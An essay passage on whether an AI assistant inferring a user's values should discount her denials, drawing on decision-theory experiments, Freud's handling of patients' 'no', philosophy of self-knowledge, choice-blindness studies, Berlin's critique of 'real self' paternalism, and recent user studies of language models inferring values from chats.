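Ruth's assistant may also find that her choices conflict with a principle she accepts. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what such a conflict means, largely because of a problem devised by Maurice Allais. In a common version, people first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure $1 million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

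The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this combination of choices. Under the principle, an outcome that both options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. The two problems differ only in such an outcome, an 89 per cent chance that pays a million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Savage made the forbidden choices himself when Allais put such a problem to him, but he later reversed one and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

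Their dispute resembles the one between Ruth and her assistant. The assistant can show her that two of her choices conflict with a principle, but she may answer that the principle is wrong. Mongin (2017) describes a short series of papers from the 1970s in which researchers inspired by Allais tried to settle such questions by experiment. They elicited the reasons behind people's choices and drew conclusions about rationality from those reasons. Mongin recommends the method to decision theorists today.

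In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with explicit arguments for the principle they had violated, and the violations persisted. The study had only 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, report that newer experiments run to current standards have confirmed the result. In those experiments, too, people often kept their choices after reading a counterargument tailored to the situation.

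### Confronting people with a rule they accepted

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before testing whether they followed them, because people have no need to obey a rule they have never accepted, however good the argument for it. The 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Subjects who accepted a rule agreed to have a choice between gambles made for them according to that rule. The choice might count for real money, with prizes of up to $30. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects accepted each of the six rules.

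The subjects then faced 33 choices, which the researchers had selected to produce as many violations as possible. One set of gambles offered a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 or a 20 per cent chance of $7. A subject might choose the $10 gamble from all three, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 one was removed. Since the $7 gamble is plainly worse than the $10 one, removing it shouldn't change the choice. This is the rule that Armstrong illustrated with a choice between two dishes.

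Finally, each subject saw an accepted rule on screen beside the choices that had broken it, with an explanation of the conflict. The subject could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across 468 violations, subjects changed the choice to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and kept both in 37 per cent. In the remaining few cases, they made some other change.

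Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that people might accept any rule an experimenter showed them, so they also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A". Only about 10 per cent accepted these. Subjects who broke an opposite rule they had accepted saw the same kind of screen. For each sensible rule, the table gives the number of violations and the percentage that ended in each way. The last column gives the results for the opposite rules.

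| Rule | Violations | Changed choice | Dropped rule | Kept both | Changed choice to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an option you didn't choose makes no difference | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 43 |
| Replacing a part that two gambles share makes no difference | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 25 |
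| Mixing both gambles with the same third one makes no difference | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 24 |
| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 44 |

Most subjects gave way on some rules and not on others. When they resolved a conflict with a sensible rule, they sided with the rule 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for an opposite rule. If they had objected to correction as such, they would have resisted it about equally whatever the rule.

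The 37 per cent who kept both are a hard case for an AI, because they endorse a principle and also the choices that violate it. Armstrong's resolution process would have to weigh one against the other without their help. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some of these people were tired. Subjects left 31 per cent of their first conflicts unresolved and 40 per cent of their last ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where refusing a rule cost $1, subjects accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to consider, and the share left unresolved rose from 33 per cent of first conflicts to 65 per cent of last ones. If Ruth leaves a contradiction unresolved at the end of a long questionnaire, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she has thought about it and is content.

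### When giving way means little

People can also accept a correction too easily. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people on the rule about mixing gambles, which is closely related to Savage's principle. 75 per cent accepted the rule and 25 per cent accepted its opposite. People whose choices broke a rule they had accepted changed those choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, whether it was the sensible rule or its opposite. The proportions who dropped the rule, or kept both the rule and their choices, were also nearly identical for the two rules.

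The assistant's calculation for when to ignore Ruth's no applies equally to a yes. If people are as likely to give in to a bad rule as to a good one, giving in is no evidence that they endorse the rule. In the laboratory it was evidence of endorsement for some rules, but online, where the subjects were less attentive and the rule was complicated, it seems to have been very weak evidence.

On one reading of the data, the people who changed their choices to fit the rule also thought less. Subjects with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which contains questions whose obvious answers are wrong, changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36 per cent to 17). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices took 28 seconds to make their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41. But Nielsen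 and Rehbeck note that fast responses often indicate strong preferences, and that the slower subjects may have been confused. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most", and was glad to have a rule and switched them all to follow it.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found good evidence for only two of the six rules, the first two in the table, that people revise towards the sensible rule more than towards its opposite. They then ran a preregistered online replication of the first with 451 people and got the same results, with smaller effects. They suggest that people may struggle with the more complicated rules because they can't see that they have broken them, even when someone points it out.

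Their negative findings vary in strength, however. For the rule about choosing the same way each time, subjects changed 79 per cent of the conflicting choices, but the comparison involves only seven violations of the opposite rule, too few to show much. For the last rule in the table, people were less willing to change their choices to fit the sensible version than the opposite one, so a shortage of data alone can't explain the missing effect.

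### People who break a rule on purpose

Herweg and colleagues objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment favoured the rules. Nonsensical alternatives could make a sensible rule look better than it would alone, and the abstract presentation gave people no reason to refuse it. Only people who accepted a rule and then broke it got the chance to revise, so the results left out anyone who rejected the rule from the start and broke it on purpose.

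The researchers ran a new experiment at the University of Bonn, with 237 subjects in the main comparison. They offered four sensible rules, which they called "choice assistants", and no nonsensical ones. Subjects could revise every relevant choice, whether or not it broke a rule. The researchers also used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules, usually the wish to avoid regret.

In one problem, the first gamble offers a 20 per cent chance of €30, a 42 per cent chance of €9 and otherwise nothing. The second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. The first is better by the last rule in the table above. But a single random number decides both payments, and whenever the second gamble pays €30, the first pays nothing. A person who would hate to learn that she had just missed €30 might choose the second. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3,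 42 per cent of 90 subjects chose the second gamble.

On average, 61 per cent of the Bonn subjects accepted each rule, from 83 per cent for the rule in this example to 40 per cent for the rule about replacing a shared part. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted in 41 per cent of cases and the others in 39 per cent, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck had found.

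Herweg and colleagues then examined how each subject treated each rule. They called a violation intentional if the person still broke the rule after the revision stage and didn't want that rule as an assistant. They called it a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit. About a quarter of the cases met one of these definitions, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. Nearly half of the subjects showed a clear pattern across all four rules, and 52 per cent of these, or about a quarter of all subjects, knowingly rejected at least one rule.

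The 70 per cent and Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47 per cent describe different groups, so they don't contradict each other. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted people who broke a rule they had accepted, while Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never accepted it and so had no commitment to break. If Ruth had never agreed that her choices should be consistent in some respect, an assistant that "corrected" them would be adding a value of its own, even if most other people hold it.

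### How much refusal is left when the circumstances change

Most of the evidence suggests that how often people reject what they are told depends on the situation. People defied the magazine's warning about C when the choice was real but complied when it wasn't, and students resisted the magazine but not the stranger. In Ohio, people accepted a rule but rejected its opposite, and they revised far more readily for some rules than for others. An AI that predicted the same rate of rejection in all these cases would often be badly wrong.

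Herweg and colleagues offer the best sign that rejection can be stable, since their subjects had seen the rule and their own choices and had a chance to reconsider. But a person who steadily refuses one rule is rejecting that rule's content. The assistant can respond by dropping the rule, which wouldn't help with someone who rejected everything it inferred.

Some subjects may have objected to having any rule choose for them, which the averages would not show, but the Bonn data put a rough limit on how many did. Such a person would have refused all four choice assistants. Only 19 per cent of subjects initially accepted fewer than two, and some of those accepted one, so fewer than 19 per cent refused all four. Even they may have had a different reason for refusing. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, about their own version of this choice, that a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow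 it anyway has little reason to hand over the decision.

The resistant students in Pennsylvania may be another source of fixed rejection. Each of them read only one piece of advice, so the experiments can't show whether the same student would have defied both the recommendation and the warning. The test proposed for Ruth would have shown this directly, because it puts opposite claims to the same person at different times.

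It is also unclear how well these rates apply to claims about a person's values. Subjects in Ohio earned about $14 for an hour, those in Pennsylvania could win at most a few granola bars, and nobody told either group anything about their character. Fitzsimons and Lehmann found no sign that students who cared more about the product reacted more strongly, but they doubted that interest in granola bars and imaginary cars varied enough to reveal such an effect. They expected more reactance where people hold well-established opinions, and Brehm's theory predicts more when the threatened option is more attractive. On both grounds, Ruth should resist more than the students did. She also has more reason to check whether the assistant is right, because she would have to live with a mistaken refusal for years.

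## The psychoanalytic patient whose denial is discounted

Psychoanalysts, unlike Ruth's assistant, had a settled theory of why a person might deny something true about herself. Sigmund Freud, who founded psychoanalysis in Vienna in the 1890s, held that people push painful wishes and memories out of awareness, which he called repression, and that these repressed wishes and memories cause symptoms. The analyst infers the hidden wish from the patient's dreams, her slips of the tongue and what she says when she voices whatever comes to mind. If the inference is right, the patient has a motive to reject it, so Freud had a reason to discount her denial before he heard it.

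Freud's *Fragment of an Analysis of a Case of Hysteria* (1905) describes an eighteen-year-old patient he called Dora. When she was fourteen, a married friend of her father's, Herr K., arranged to be alone with her and kissed her, and she tore herself away in disgust. He later propositioned her beside a lake, and she slapped him. Her father thought she had imagined the second incident. Freud accepted that both had happened, but he inferred, partly from the care she took of Herr K.'s children, that she had been in love with the man for years. Dora denied it at first, and later admitted only that she might have been in love with him before the incident at the lake. Freud wrote that an inquirer must not "rest content with the first 'no'", and he treated a patient's "no" to a repressed thought as a measure of how strongly the patient was repressing it. Dora ended the treatment after three months,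 which Freud called an act of vengeance.

Freud also asked how a girl in love could feel insulted by a proposal that was neither tactless nor offensive. Marcus (1974) considers the question rhetorical and wonders whether the slap was as brutal a refusal as Freud claimed. The simplest answer is that she wasn't in love, but Freud assumed in his question that she was.

### Freud's answer to the charge

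Freud had become more careful by the time of *Constructions in Analysis* (1937). There he reports that a well-known scientist had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose", because they take a patient's agreement to show that the interpretation is right and treat his disagreement as resistance, which also shows that it is right. *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2021), a commentary in French and German, adds that the accuser may well be the patient.

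Freud replied that analysts distrust both a yes and a no. He used the word "construction" for a piece of forgotten early life that the analyst puts together and describes to the patient, for example that he had his mother to himself until a second baby came. If the patient says yes, he may recognise the truth, he may mean nothing by it, or he may be agreeing to keep something worse hidden. Freud gave the yes no weight unless the patient then recalled new memories that completed and extended the construction.

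Freud thought a patient's no was worth even less than a yes. In rare cases it was legitimate dissent, but far more often it expressed resistance, which something else in the treatment could have provoked just as easily as the construction. A no was therefore "no evidence of the correctness of a construction", though compatible with it. The only safe conclusion was that the construction was incomplete. Since Freud held that every construction is incomplete, an analyst could always draw this conclusion and so never had to consider that the part he had already described was false.

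Freud put more trust in indirect signs. One was the remark "I should never have thought that", which he took to mean that the analyst was right about the patient's unconscious. Another was an association that resembled the construction. A third was a slip in the denial itself. When Freud suggested that the name "Jauner" in a patient's dreams stood for *Gauner*, a swindler, the patient tried to call this *gewagt*, far-fetched, but said "jewagt", making the same switch from g to j. In patients whose guilt or need to suffer made them resist recovery, he expected a correct construction to make the symptoms worse and a wrong one to change nothing.

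These signs are weaker than Freud believed. People also say they would never have thought of something when it is false. The patient who said "jewagt" had just heard a word with its *g* and *j* exchanged, which could make anyone misspeak. New memories are better evidence, but only if the analyst hasn't prompted them. Freud thought critics had enormously exaggerated the danger of suggestion and said he had never abused it in his own practice. Gagnon (1967) describes a common belief among analysts that wrong constructions "fall on barren ground", so a construction can be judged by the new material it produces. That test fails with any patient who has learned what material the analyst hopes to hear.

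Freud claimed no authority for any single construction. He called it a conjecture, said that analysts don't argue with a patient who denies it, and judged it by the later course of the analysis. The scientist's accusation was therefore too simple, but Freud's answer works only if something later in the analysis could count against the analyst.

### Whether the patient can ever correct the theory

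The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no observation could refute Freud's theory. He held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and complained that Freud's followers saw confirmations everywhere and attributed other people's disbelief to repressions that still needed treatment. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, traces the argument that followed. Some critics said the theory was too vague to imply anything definite, while others blamed its defenders for refusing to say what evidence would count against it. Frank Cioffi went furthest, arguing that Freud's procedures served to avoid refutation. He said that Freud would, for example, state a hypothesis narrowly and then read it more broadly once contrary evidence appeared.

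Jürgen Habermas tried to give the patient more authority. He thought that an analyst's general interpretations hold only so far as patients recognise themselves in them. Yet he also held that a patient's rejection does not refute an interpretation, because her resistance may be too strong for her to accept it, so only her acceptance is decisive.

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics who turned to psychoanalysis in the 1970s, rejected both positions. He pointed out, against Habermas, that scientists can always blame a failed prediction on something other than the theory, such as a faulty thermometer. An analyst who discounts a denial as resistance does the same thing. But a scientist can test the thermometer in boiling water, and the analyst needs a comparable check on the patient's denials.

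Grünbaum argued, against Popper, that evidence could show Freud's theory to be false. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he recalls proposing an epidemiological test of Freud's view that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. If it does, paranoia should become rarer where the taboo on homosexuality weakens. This would test the general theory, but it wouldn't help an analyst determine whether Dora loved Herr K.

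### Whether a cure would settle it

Therapy might provide the independent check. In a 1917 lecture, Freud said that a patient's conflicts are resolved only if what the analyst tells him tallies with what is real in him. Grünbaum (1985), in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, called this the Tally Argument. Its premises are that only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis, and that only correct insight can cure it. If both are true and the patient recovers, the analyst's main interpretations must have been right, whatever the patient said about them at the time. The argument would also answer the worry about suggestion, because a patient who had been talked into a false belief would stay ill.

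The premises are hard to defend. Hans Eysenck argued in 1952 that no adequate study showed psychoanalysis worked better than no treatment, and that about two thirds of untreated people improved anyway. If neuroses can clear up without analysis, correct insight from an analyst isn't necessary for recovery. Grünbaum thought nobody had shown that analysis worked better than rival treatments either.

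Von Eckardt explains that even a higher recovery rate wouldn't be enough, because treatment includes more than the elements the theory says are effective. Along with interpretations, an analyst offers regular attention and the hope of getting better. If the attention and hope cause the improvement, the interpretations are a placebo, and patients would improve even if they were false. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (2022) describes this as the classic charge against Freud's theory. Grünbaum complimented Freud for seeing that he needed an argument against this charge, but Derksen (2022) disputes the compliment in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*

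An assistant that judged its inferences by results would face the same difficulty. Suppose it decides that Ruth is a frightened careerist, encourages her to move, and finds her happier a year later. She may be happier because the encouragement helped, or because the new job is close to her mother. To credit the inference, the assistant would need to know how people like Ruth fare when given the same encouragement based on a different inference.

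### When a denial could support the inference

A denial supports an inference only if people deny such inferences more often when they are true than when they are false. Suppose an analyst thinks a construction is as likely to be right as wrong, and patients deny half of all correct constructions (the figures are invented). The effect of a denial then depends on how often patients deny incorrect constructions, by the same arithmetic that the assistant applied to Ruth's no.

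| Share of wrong constructions that patients deny | Belief in the construction after a denial |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.36 |

Resistance explains why patients might deny half of the correct constructions, but how informative a denial is also depends on how often they deny false ones. Most people object when told something false about their childhood or their marriage. If patients deny false constructions as often as correct ones, a denial is uninformative, and if they deny false ones more often, it is evidence against the analyst's construction, though perhaps only slight.

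Freud's paper implies an answer that he did not draw from it. He wrote that a patient who hears a wrong construction seems untouched by it and says neither yes nor no. If he was right, wrong constructions seldom produce denials, the first row of the table applies, and a "no" is good evidence that the construction is correct. But he also wrote, more cautiously, that a "no" is not evidence of correctness. The two statements are consistent only if correct constructions seldom produce denials either, which is not what he reported.

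An analyst who treats denial as support for his interpretation must lose confidence in it when the patient responds in any other way. In the first row, a denial raises his belief from 0.5 to 0.83, and any other response must lower it to 0.36, because the beliefs he could end up with, weighted by their probability, must average to the one he starts with. Freud came close to accepting that some responses must lower the analyst's confidence when he said that silence suggests a mistake, but he added that the patient's reaction may only be late.

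To justify counting denial as support for a claim, researchers would have to measure how often people deny true claims and how often they deny false ones. They would need to know which claims were true from a source other than the patient's reaction or the analyst's theory. For childhood events, they could use family letters or hospital records. They could then have analysts present true and false constructions without knowing which were which. The false constructions would have to be as unwelcome as the true ones, since people may deny an insult more readily than a compliment, regardless of truth. Presenting false constructions would risk planting false memories, so an ethics committee might well refuse to approve the study.

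Wishes leave no such records, so the nearest substitute is probably a later choice by someone who doesn't know what the expert inferred, although researchers would again need a human model to interpret that choice. They would also have to look at individuals, since an average can hide a few people who deny only what is true, as it hid the resistant students in the granola-bar experiment.

### The person's authority over her own values

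Many philosophers think that treating a denial as one more observation for an expert to interpret misunderstands a person's relation to her own mind. In essays from the 1980s and 1990s, Crispin Wright argued that a person's sincere statement about what she believes, hopes or intends counts as true by default. It has this standing because deferring to what people say is part of how we identify their beliefs and intentions in the first place, not because she observes herself more closely than others can. Others need a specific reason to overrule her, such as conduct that makes no sense if what she says is true.

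A general theory that patients resist the truth isn't a reason of this kind, because it applies to every patient and every claim. Freud had particular observations about Dora, including how she treated Herr K.'s children. But a girl can be fond of children without loving their father, so her conduct made sense if her denial was true. By Wright's standard, her denial should have stood unless she withdrew it.

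Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a different reason for deferring. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. In the same way, when Ruth asks whether her career should come first, she weighs what is good about each kind of life. In answering, she partly reports what she thinks and partly makes up her mind. When she says that her career comes first, she takes a position she can be held to. An assistant that responds with three years of calendar entries treats that commitment as a prediction about her behavior.

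Moran discusses a patient in analysis who becomes convinced, from her own behaviour and the analyst's interpretations, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she considers whether that person did betray her, she concludes that they didn't. The feeling may be real and may explain much of what she does, but she doesn't endorse it. A claim about what drives a person can therefore be true even when it conflicts with a true claim about what she values, and her denial has much more authority over claims about her values.

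This authority has limits. Ruth can't make it true that she will enjoy a new job, or that fear played no part when she turned down the last one, just by saying so. If she says her career comes first but never gives up anything for it, her statement eventually stops explaining what she does, and that is the kind of specific reason Wright allows for discounting what she says.

### People who defend choices they did not make

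Psychologists have found that sincere people are often wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

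The shoppers' denials were sincere but, for the group as a whole, wrong. They were mistaken about what had caused a choice, though, and none of them would have said they valued stockings for being on the right. The experiment therefore gives an assistant some reason to doubt Ruth when she says fear had nothing to do with her refusals, but much less reason to doubt what she says she cares about.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature,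 such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen didn't have. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The same group found the effect among supermarket shoppers tasting jam and tea, who noticed no more than a third of the switches. In 2014 Taya and colleagues repeated the experiment in Singapore with faces on a computer, and fewer than half of their participants ever detected a switch. The effect extends beyond trivial choices. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on moral questions, secretly reversed two of the statements they had answered, and asked them to explain their answers. About 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

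Choice blindness does show that people's reports about themselves are unreliable, but it discredits agreement far more than denial. Suppose people object to a quarter of the switched photographs and never object to one they really chose. If half the photographs are switched, someone's acceptance of a photograph raises the chance that she chose it only from 0.5 to 0.57, while an objection makes it certain that she didn't. Freud thought a no was even weaker evidence than a yes, but in these experiments it is much stronger.

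A patient's denial of a repressed wish might still work differently, since people have no motive to hide which photograph they preferred. But the experiments undermine Freud's confidence about suggestion. Taya and colleagues also found that people's ratings moved towards the face they had been led to believe they chose. If hearing a false account of a choice can change a preference, a patient who comes to share her analyst's view of her may do so because he influenced her.

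### The real self and the people who speak for it

An expert who discounts a denial may go on to act against it. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, describes how that step leads from an ideal of freedom to tyranny. The ideal starts as the harmless wish to be one's own master. Thinkers who take up this wish divide the person into a higher self, which is rational and knows what is good for her, and a lower self made up of impulses. They then decide that someone else, such as a party or a state, knows what the higher self wants. Rulers who accept this can ignore what people say they want and coerce them in the name of what they "really" want.

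Berlin granted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for their own good. A government might make parents send their children to school and admit that it is overriding their wishes. He objected to the claim that people's real selves have already agreed, so they aren't being coerced at all. TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes his description of an elite that may "exercise compulsion to rationalise the irrational section of society". In the view of such an elite, people who protest only confirm that they are irrational.

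His argument doesn't depend on the elite being wrong. Even if a person's denial is worthless as evidence about her values, it can still be a refusal. Correctly inferring what she wants doesn't give anyone her permission. Dora sometimes believed that her father had handed her over to Herr K. in return for Herr K. tolerating her father's affair with Frau K. If so, an expert's finding that she loved Herr K. was convenient for both men. Her father hoped Freud would talk her out of believing in the affair, and although Freud didn't, a less independent doctor might have.

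The best reply to Berlin is that some people come to endorse what they first denied. Freud, in *Dream Psychology*, describes a patient who insisted that she loved her husband, although her dreams and symptoms suggested that she regretted the marriage. Once she remembered a time when she had known that she didn't love him, her symptoms disappeared and she stopped resisting the interpretation. More ordinary cases are common. A man who denies for years that he drinks too much may stop, and later wish that his family had pressed him harder. Nobody could have helped him without doubting his denial.

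However, a person's later endorsement is good evidence only if they wouldn't have endorsed the opposite after similar pressure, and choice blindness suggests that many people would. It also comes too late to justify what the expert does in the meantime, since anyone can promise that the people he overrules will thank him. Freud wrote that after he interpreted Dora's second dream, she stopped disputing that she loved Herr K. But Freud had kept pressing the idea on her, and she began the next session by announcing that it was her last, so she may only have been tired of arguing. Fifteen months after she left, she visited Freud and told him that she had made Herr K. admit what happened at the lake, and Freud promised to forgive her for depriving him of the chance to cure her more thoroughly.

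## Users shown the values a language model has inferred from their conversations

In 2026, several groups of researchers put people in nearly the same position as Ruth, whose assistant works from her messages. The researchers had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, infer values or goals from people's chats or computer use, and recorded how people responded to the results. They had no theory like Freud's to explain in advance why someone might say no, and asked people for their reasons.

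### A chart of values from a month of chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot called Day for about a month. The researchers instructed Day to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. The participants sent it an average of 159 messages about their jobs, dinners, video games and worries. They also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, such as tradition and achievement, with three questions each. A language model then answered the same 57 questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

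In an interview, each participant explored a map of topics that the AI had drawn from the chats, and could click on a topic to see the messages and reasoning behind it. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate. Later they compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers, and five preferred the AI's. Participants weren't told which chart was which, so this result is only weak evidence about whether people mind an AI describing them, but it does show that most of them found the AI's description less accurate than their own.

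The AI gave the same answer as the participant to 30 per cent of the questions, and came within one point on the six-point scale for 64 per cent. Random answers would match 17 per cent of the time and come within a point 44 per cent of the time, so the AI had learned something about the participants, but guessing alone would account for much of the 64 per cent.

Most of the reasons people gave for disagreeing were about content. One man had rated wealth as important to him, and the AI disagreed partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another said he cared a great deal about nature, but the AI rated it low and missed the connection he saw between nature and his meditation. A woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The AI concluded that avoiding public shame mattered greatly to her, but she said she didn't really care what other people thought.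 Several people also pointed out that Day had seen only part of their lives.

Some participants changed their minds when they read the AI's reasoning. One realised that she had misread questions about leadership. Another, who had said she cared about nature, accepted the AI's lower rating as fair because she did little about it.

One man's change of mind is harder to interpret. He had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the AI rated it 2 because the subject never came up in his chats. When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement, since people can value something without discussing it with a chatbot. But he may also have learned something about himself. Researchers could test this by showing people equally fluent arguments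 for ratings the AI hadn't given and seeing whether they accepted those too.

### Opposite accounts of the same person

The same study ran a test similar to the one proposed for Ruth, in which the assistant presents opposite claims to the same person. Each participant read four AI-written answers to each of five questions and rated every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Participants supplied three of the questions themselves, such as one they might ask a possible new friend. For each question, one answer drew on the person's chats, one on the questionnaire, and one on random values, while the fourth was meant to express the opposite of the person's views. Participants didn't know which was which. The table gives the average ratings.

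| Basis of the AI's answer | Question about wealth | Question about community and freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants generally accepted answers based on what they had said and rejected the opposite ones. If most had rejected any account of themselves, the scores in all four rows would have been low. One or two people could still have rejected everything without it showing in the average, and anyone who strongly objects to such analysis probably wouldn't volunteer for a month of it.

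The ratings measure style as well as values. Some participants said that an answer expressed what they believed but not how they would say it, and an answer could also get the tone right and the belief wrong. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that a model can match a population without matching a particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that, on questions about work, language-model copies of particular people expressed more concern for things like sustainability and work-life balance than the people themselves did, and less for career development and a firm's prestige. An assistant with the same bias would tend to underestimate how much Ruth's career matters to her, and she would be correcting it if she rejected what it inferred.

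### Accurate inferences that people did not want

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied objections to the process more directly. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts from the messages and inferred things the users hadn't said about their personality, relationships, goals and other parts of their lives. The tool linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added those it identified as most sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

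Users judged 166 of the inferences accurate and about 34 inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the inaccurate ones, about two in three, but only 15 of the accurate ones, fewer than one in ten. Most of the discomfort was therefore with inferences they considered wrong, although people may also call an inference inaccurate because they dislike it.

The 15 accurate but uncomfortable inferences included emotional troubles, unpublished research and a legal record connected with gender identity. In 23 cases, which may overlap with these 15, people agreed that an inference was accurate but saw no good reason for the system to have it. Twelve of the 18 participants objected to inferences that went beyond what they used ChatGPT for. One man used it for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about his family. Nine participants questioned whether the system needed the information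 at all.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, rating their comfort at an average of 1.74 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't. A woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to be able to work it out from her conversations. Ruth might object less if she could watch the assistant's picture of her develop than if it announced a conclusion after three years.

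People also cared who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside services using it to take actions. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 70 per cent said they weren't uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 85 per cent worried about companies building profiles of people's values. These objections to process depend on who uses the inference and why, so they aren't the unconditional kind Armstrong described. Monteiro and colleagues found that people wanted the system to correct wrong inferences, but some were content for it to keep accurate ones if it restricted who could use them.

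### Letting the person edit the inference

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) present Tempo, a system they built that infers a person's long-term goals, which they call strivings, and lets her change them.

1. The user answers twelve questions about her roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. The questions don't ask her to state her goals.
2. Tempo takes screenshots while she uses her computer, and a language model describes what is on the screen.
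3. The model groups these descriptions into actions, such as looking up a footballer after a chat about a match, and then into activities that recur over several days.
4. It infers strivings from the activities, then criticises its own list and merges strivings that overlap.
5. The user can trace each striving back to the activities and screenshots behind it. She can rewrite it, remove it, merge it with another or assign an activity to a different striving.
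6. Tempo treats her changes as fixed. The model must fit later inferences around them, and the software blocks it from altering anything she has edited.

One of the researchers found that Tempo had inferred from some administrative messages that he wanted to be more visible in his field. When he removed that activity, the system reassigned the messages to his research and merged two strivings.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the strivings on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave 80 per cent of the strivings at least 1 for accuracy, and 87 per cent at least 1 for reflecting their priorities. Tempo stated some incorrect strivings confidently. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

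Tempo doesn't wait for users to approve a striving, however, and keeps it if they do nothing. An earlier system asked people to approve a value first. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it answers a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. A second chatbot interviewed each participant about what they pay attention to in similar choices and summarised the answer on a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The process compared different people's values only after this step. Ninety-seven per cent ended up with a card, and 89 per cent felt well represented.

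If an assistant asks Ruth to confirm that she puts security first, it reveals what it has inferred about her, and she may object to being told. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, suggests that a system asking permission to use a memory should avoid revealing the memory in the question. An assistant could likewise ask Ruth whether she wants to hear its view of her priorities before stating it.

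### Why approval is weak evidence

Psychologists have known since 1949 that people accept vague personality descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. This tendency, called the Barnum effect, also influences how people judge AI. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people given fictitious predictions about themselves considered the positive ones more valid and more personal.

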